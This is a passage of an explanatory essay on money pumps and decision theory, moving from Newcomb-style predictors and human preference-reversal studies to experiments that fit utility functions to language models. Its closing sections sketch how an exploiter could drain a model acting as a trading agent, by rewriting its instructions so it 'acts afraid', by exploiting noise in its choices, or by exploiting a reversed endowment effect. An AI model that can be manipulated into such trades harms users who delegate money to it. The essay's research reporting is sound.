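Because a causal theorist always buys a box, a seller can profit even if she predicts his choice only slightly better than chance. With 51% accuracy, any prize between $2 and about $2.04 works. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that by October 2020 had won 61% more often than it had lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

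Tossing a coin would make the buyer unpredictable, and he would then gain 50 cents on average. However, a causal theorist never strictly prefers the coin to the better-looking box, so his theory doesn't require him to use it. A seller who could see him toss the coin could also empty both boxes when he did.

Another reply is that an agent's perspective can reasonably change between Monday and Tuesday. Before the predictor examines them, causal theorists would pay to commit themselves to taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, because the commitment would affect what the predictor puts in it. Afterwards they want both boxes. Evidential theorists similarly change their minds if both boxes are transparent and they see what is inside. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that something happens in those cases to explain the change. Here, nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday, and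 the buyer ends up with a sure loss.

The buyer could instead decide on Monday what to do on both days and keep to that plan. He would not pay the 20 cents, because refusing both offers costs nothing. Like resolute choice, this prevents the sure loss. But the predictions are already fixed by then, so a box still looks worth buying to him, with or without Monday's offer. If he buys one, he loses 25 cents on average.

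A more promising fix is for the buyer to use several sets of credences at once, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is probably empty. If he judges each box by the least favourable set, he buys neither, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But this gives up the single exact credence that an expected-utility calculation normally uses.

Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that their case is a devastating counterexample to standard causal decision theory. It is at least strong evidence that a causal theorist whose choices can be predicted shouldn't rely on his utility function to protect him from exploitation. Evidential decision theory avoids both losses here, but in 2015 Conitzer published a Dutch book against evidential theorists in the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about someone who may wake up with no memory of having woken before.

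### What the axioms leave open

An agent can suffer any of these losses while satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms at every moment. The axioms concern preferences at a single moment, so they don't require tomorrow's utility function to match today's. They allow utility to have no upper limit, at least when each prospect has finitely many outcomes. They also take probabilities as given, so they don't settle whether an agent should use probabilities conditional on its own choice.

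An agent is therefore protected from sure losses only if its utility function stays the same from one offer to the next and a good predictor can't exploit its decision rule. There must also be limits on the stakes and the number of offers, or the agent must be able to leave or commit itself in advance. A low enough limit on the stakes also stops Pascal from handing over his wallet, if he would rather keep it.

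Different agents find different conditions for avoiding exploitation hard to meet. A shopper sees a finite number of offers with modest stakes, but she may weigh next month's pleasures differently when next month comes. A computer program can have a utility function that never changes, but anyone with a copy of the program can find out in advance what it will buy.

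## What inconsistency costs people, markets and language models

The dean, the ticket tout and the recruiter have an easier job than exploiters in real life, because they know exactly what their victims prefer and the victims trade with them willingly. To find out how much inconsistency costs in practice, economists have traded against people in laboratories, examined supermarket purchases and proved theorems about competitive markets. Several research groups have also recently fitted utility functions to the choices of language models.

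### Trading against people in the laboratory

Suppose someone can choose between a safe bet with a 90% chance of $10 and a long shot with a 10% chance of $95. In cases like this, many people choose the safe bet but put a higher cash value on the long shot. Economists call this preference reversal. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, is relatively rare, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the pattern.

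If she values the safe bet at $8 and the long shot at $12, and will trade at those prices, an exploiter can make three trades with her:

1. He sells her the long shot for $12.
2. He swaps it for the safe bet, which she prefers.
3. He buys the safe bet from her for $8.

She now has no bet and $4 less.

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien studied this kind of trading in the laboratory in *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (1985). In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) made participants whose choices and valuations conflicted go through a losing cycle of trades. When participants repeated the same tasks and lost money each time they were inconsistent, they quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also avoided losses in new tasks of the same kind.

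The trades were compulsory, so the experiment shows how people react to such losses, not whether they would have agreed to the trades. Someone who says the long shot is worth $12 might refuse to pay that much for it. People usually demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. If she would pay at most $7 for the long shot and sell the safe bet for no less than $8, the exploiter loses a dollar on the cycle. Having separate buying and selling prices protects her, as it protected the bettor with the rain tickets.

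Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) review several follow-up studies in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. In one, the lesson carried over to hypothetical choices about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In another, made-up examples of money pumps had much the same effect as real losses. The main change was that people put lower values on long shots, even in lotteries unrelated to preference reversal. The experience therefore changed how much people valued certain risks, as well as making their answers more consistent.

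Loomes and colleagues doubt that this explains much everyday behaviour. They argue that people outside the laboratory seldom meet an obvious money pump except in a confidence trick. A simple habit, such as ignoring unsolicited offers from strangers, probably protects them, and a person can have that habit without consistent preferences.

### What ordinary markets teach

People might still learn to be consistent through ordinary trading, but only from mistakes that lose them something. Suppose a bet is worth $5 to someone, and she bids $8 for it at an auction where the winners all pay the same market price. If the price turns out to be $6, she pays $1 more than the bet is worth to her and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is $9, she doesn't get the bet, and if it is $4, she gets a bargain, so in either case she doesn't find out that her bid was too high.

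Preference reversals became less common in an earlier experiment in which people sold bets at repeated auctions. Loomes and colleagues offer another explanation for results like this, which doesn't require anyone to notice a mistake. In these auctions, the person who asked for the least sold the bet at the second-lowest asking price. With more than three sellers, that price is below the typical asking price. If people adjust their own prices towards the ones they have just seen, they will ask for less in the next round. The effect should be larger for long shots, because a wider range of prices seems reasonable for them, and reversals would then become rarer.

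Their own experiment controlled for this effect. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank as the market went on, but preference reversals did not go away.

Researchers also disagree about how inconsistent people were to begin with. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed existing experiments and found that choices and prices agreed better when participants had a financial incentive to state their true values. With such incentives, a model of people with stable preferences who sometimes make errors fitted the data as well as any model could. If so, some participants may have had a utility function but applied it unreliably.

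### The money pump index

Supermarket data provide evidence about people who don't know that anyone is testing them. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), Echenique, Lee and Shum measure a shopper's inconsistency by the share of her spending that someone could extract by trading against her. Here is a simple example with two monthly shopping trips:

| | Coffee price | Cereal price | Packets of coffee bought | Boxes of cereal bought | Total spent | Cost of the other month's basket |
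|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | $5 | $4 | 6 | 4 | $46 | $44 |
| Month 2 | $4 | $5 | 4 | 6 | $46 | $44 |

In each month, the shopper could have bought the other month's basket and had $2 left over, so she seems to prefer the first basket in month 1 and the second in month 2. If there is always something she wants more of, no fixed utility function fits both purchases.

An arbitrager who knew this could buy the first basket at month 2's prices for $44 and sell it to her at month 1's prices for $46. He could also buy the second basket at month 1's prices and sell it to her at month 2's, making $4 in total. She spent $92 over the two months, so her money pump index is 4/92, or about 4.3%.

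For a cycle of n purchases, the index is

Σ pᵏ · (xᵏ − xᵏ⁺¹) ÷ Σ pᵏ · xᵏ,

where pᵏ lists the prices at purchase k, xᵏ lists the quantities bought, and the basket that follows the last one is the first. The numerator is the arbitrager's profit and the denominator is what the shopper spent.

Echenique and colleagues calculate the index only for purchases that already reveal a cycle of preferences, because the numerator can be positive even when purchases are consistent. Suppose someone buys 10 packets of coffee at $1 each and then, after a pay rise, 12 packets at $2 each. An arbitrager who bought 12 at the low price and 10 at the high one, then sold her the quantities she wanted at each price, would make $2. But buying more coffee after a pay rise is not inconsistent. Different standards of consistency therefore need different money pumps. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson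 and Quah, 2024) discusses two notions of a money pump, which correspond to two notions of utility maximisation.

The data cover the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in an American city between 1991 and 1993. Echenique and colleagues divided the two years into 26 periods of four weeks. They found that 396 households were inconsistent at least once, though the median was only two inconsistent pairs of periods out of a possible 325. The index averaged about 6%, which is $12.80 on a typical monthly food bill of $213. It was higher for older, poorer and less educated households.

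Even this may overstate the inconsistency. The data use supermarket shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less because they had coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors of this size could explain the violations, and could not reject the hypothesis that every household was rational. Their test is biased towards not rejecting rationality, but it rejected rationality in even 5% of cases only when they assumed price errors a fifth as large.

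Among simulated households that divided the same budgets between products at random, only three or four out of 494 were inconsistent. Passing this kind of test is therefore poor evidence that someone is choosing carefully or has a utility function in any interesting sense.

No real arbitrager was buying groceries in one month to resell them to these households in another, so the 6% measures the households' potential loss. An arbitrager would also have had to search among about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles over the 26 periods. Echenique and colleagues checked cycles of up to four purchases. In a comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that calculating a household's mean or median index is computationally hard.

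### How competition protects inconsistent consumers

Omohundro expected inconsistent people to lose money in markets, because others can profit by finding the inconsistency. But if many traders find the same inconsistency, they have to compete for the customer. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) gives the example of someone who believes that eating an apple will save her life and would pay $10 million for one. At a market with many stalls, she pays the same price as everyone else. She would overpay only if she believed the apple had to come from one particular farm and the farmer knew this.

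Laibson and Yariv proved that in a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. This holds even if she has false beliefs about her own future behaviour and her preferences change over time. At each moment, though, her preferences must be time-separable, meaning that she values a plan by adding up a separate value for each period.

The spender with £1,200 and logarithmic utility, who gives the current month twice the weight of any later one, illustrates this. Suppose she has £600 for the first month, £400 for the second and £200 for the third. She is naive, meaning she expects to keep to whatever plan she makes today. The table adapts Laibson's figures for a single trader and for many.

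| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amounts | £600 | £400 | £200 |
| One trader, after the first trade | £583 | £291 | £291 |
| One trader, after the second trade | £583 | £367 | £184 |
| Competing traders, after the first trade | £600 | £300 | £300 |
| Competing traders, after the second trade | £600 | £400 | £200 |

In month 1, she will pay to have equal amounts in the two later months. In month 2, she will pay again to have more of the remaining money immediately. A single trader can charge her the most she will accept each time, which leaves her with less in every month and £67 poorer overall. If traders compete, they make both exchanges at cost, and she finishes where she began.

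The result depends on trading being free. If every trade carries a fee, the naive spender pays two fees and gains nothing. An earlier version of Laibson and Yariv's paper concludes that Dutch books are then plausible only if people misjudge their own future behaviour. Someone who knows she will reverse the first trade has no reason to make it.

The theorem is also about preferences that change over time, so it doesn't cover the professor, whose preferences form a cycle at a single moment. It doesn't cover someone whose enjoyment of wine today depends on whether she drank it yesterday either, because her preferences aren't time-separable. Selden and Wei offer effective consistency as an alternative to time-separability.

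A consumer can avoid a Dutch book and still do badly. Suppose someone has the same preferences as the spender but correctly predicts what she will do later. She starts with £500 for month 1, £400 for month 2 and £300 for month 3, and in a competitive market she ends up with £600, £400 and £200. She has lost no money, so this isn't a Dutch book, but Laibson shows that in every month she is worse off, by the standards she has in that month, than if the market had been closed. In month 1, she thinks the extra £100 isn't worth losing £100 from month 3. She takes it anyway because she knows that if she left £700 for the last two months, she would overspend in month 2, spending £467 and leaving £233 for month 3.

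Competition also fails to protect people from charges they don't notice. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to run, and half the customers don't know about hidden fees of $60. The others avoid the fees, but with effort they value at $10. Competition drives the basic price down to $70, so that the average customer pays $100. The unwary pay $130, while for the wary the account costs $80 including their effort. If a rival offers an account for $100 with no hidden fees and explains the first bank's fees to everyone, the customers who learn about them stay with the first bank, because avoiding the fees there costs them only $80. No bank gains by explaining the fees, which Laibson calls the curse of education. The unwary customers lose money because they lack information, and their preferences may be perfectly consistent.

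### Is there still pressure towards consistency?

In *On Money Pumps* (2001), the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden showed that behaviour can break the standard consistency conditions and still be safe from money pumps. The game-show contestant who keeps lottery 4 and turns down the million is one example. Sartre's young man is another, if he remembers the boots he gave up.

Katja Grace argues that inconsistency creates "a force" towards goal-directed behaviour. Her argument requires inconsistent agents to do worse by their own standards often enough to have a reason to change, but not every one of them has to lose money. Chu and Chu's participants fit this description well, since they lost money within minutes of giving inconsistent answers, could see why, and changed their answers.

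The pressure to be consistent looks much weaker elsewhere. No arbitrager profits from grocery shoppers' inconsistencies, so shoppers have little reason to remove them. Competition between traders protects naive spenders from losses that might have taught them something. When people do respond to a loss, they may simply learn to avoid the situation. Someone who stops answering the door to salesmen is safer, but her preferences may be just as inconsistent.

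Grace's argument is therefore most convincing for agents that can see what they lose by being inconsistent and can easily change their own preferences. Omohundro's self-improving machine would be one. A separate question is whether present-day AI systems have anything like preferences to improve, and researchers have begun to test this on language models.

### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

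Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and required each model to answer "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

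Because the answers varied, they used a model of choice in which an outcome's utility is not one fixed number. Each time the question comes up, the utility of outcome x is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] ÷ √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the parrot has a mean of 1, a goldfish has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit the recorded answers, and the researchers check how well these predict answers that played no part in the fitting.

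The fit improved as the language models got larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of randomly selected sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Answering by coin toss would produce a cycle in 25% of such sets, so the low rate is strong evidence of a ranking. The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

The evidence for Completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat confident answers that stay the same across different versions of a question as a sign of Completeness. But a model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap, a problem Benavoli and colleagues raised about human judges.

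Most of this concerns an as-if utility function, but Mazeika and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. They trained linear formulas to predict an outcome's utility from that activity, and in larger models these formulas predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. The activity therefore contains information about utility, but this doesn't establish that the models use it to choose.

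*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome: saving the lives of people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and adopting various policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

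In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the axioms directly by asking language models questions about Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity and Independence. Models that reasoned at length before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. No model preferred an investment that was worse in both respects. On a transitivity scale where 1 means no cycles, eleven models scored above 0.95, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

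The same models were sensitive to things that should make no difference. When the two investments were identical, most models strongly favoured one position on the list, although this loses no money. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others also changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. On a scale where 1 means the extra option has no effect, scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Buchanan and Foster found that the extra option usually did not change which of the original two a model preferred, so it matters mainly when those two are nearly tied.

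### Prices that don't match choices

A model can rank options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this with flights, flats and hotel rooms in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked how much the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another.

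Suppose a model answers that a guest would pay up to $500 for room X and $620 for room Y. If X costs $400 and Y costs $480, X is $100 below the guest's limit and Y is $140 below, so the guest should prefer Y until its price rises by $40. If the model instead answers that Y would have to be $20 cheaper for the guest to prefer it, its two answers imply different choices of room.

Ford and colleagues looked for the set of dollar values that best fitted all of a model's average answers. The typical remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and flats, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Repeating the questions didn't remove the disagreement, and no model passed the test for consistency overall. The two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model.

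This closely resembles preference reversal in people, who also give one ranking when they choose and another when they name prices. It doesn't contradict the 94.4% in Zhou and Ackerman's study, because they asked only one kind of question and needed the answers to fit only a noisy ranking, whereas Ford and colleagues asked two kinds and required the dollar amounts to agree. Ford and colleagues also had the models judge what somebody else would want, so the results are more informative about using a model as a shopping assistant than about any preferences of its own.

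### Do the fitted utilities guide behaviour?

A utility function that fits a model's answers to "A or B?" might have no influence on anything else the model does. Mazeika and colleagues first checked this with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences carry over to open questions, but the model is still only stating which outcome it prefers.

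Zhou and Ackerman set a harder test. They asked each model to write a competition entry, such as an essay or a summary of a grant proposal, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing which outcome had been promised.

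Judges compared 8,400 pairs of entries. Excluding ties, they picked the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the seven models wrote reliably better for a preferred outcome on any of the four tasks.

By itself, this might mean only that the models were already doing their best, as an agent that found writing effortless would for either cause. But when Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to try hard, the models' entries won 76.8% of the time, so they had plenty of room to improve. The prize did have some effect on the writing, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no cause attached. The researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this may reflect that training more than the models' own rankings.

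A model might also have doubted that the sponsor existed. Even so, the result is good evidence that a fitted utility function need not motivate a model the way a prize motivates a person. An earlier study that Zhou and Ackerman discuss had more mixed results. Models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had little clear effect on how well they performed tasks.

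### Could someone money-pump a language model?

A model could be exploited even if its fitted utilities matched its choices well and influenced its behaviour, because the noise in those utilities can by itself cost the model money. Suppose a model finds a parrot and a hamster equally good on average, and an exploiter repeatedly offers to swap whichever pet the model has for the other, at a price of one cent. If the model draws its utilities afresh for each offer, it accepts just under half of them. After 100 offers, it has one of the two pets and is about 50 cents poorer. An agent with a fixed utility function that valued the pets equally would have refused every offer.

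An exploiter might also change the model's preferences. Tak and colleagues gave models a choice between $5 for certain and a 10% chance of $100. A reasoning model usually takes the gamble, which is worth $10 on average, but one told to act afraid took the $5. An exploiter who controlled the model's instructions could tell it to act afraid, buy the gamble from it for $5, then remove that instruction and sell the gamble back for $9. Steering models in this way also slightly reduced how often they satisfied the axioms.

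The same study reports that reasoning models show a reversed endowment effect. People tend to value things more once they own them, so they ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. If a model's buying price is instead higher than its selling price, an exploiter could sell it a mug for $6 and buy it back for $5, without needing a cycle of three goods.

These schemes are extrapolated from answers to separate questions. Buchanan and Foster warn that a trader could use a money pump to take wealth from someone who had delegated decisions to a model. But they asked each question in a new session, as Ford and colleagues did, so the model had no record of earlier trades. A direct test would give a model some money, show it a series of offers in advance, and compare its final holdings with what it would have kept by refusing them all.

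Models might do better on such a test than their inconsistencies suggest. A model trained on text about money pumps may recognise one and refuse to trade, just as a person with inconsistent preferences can refuse a salesman's offer.
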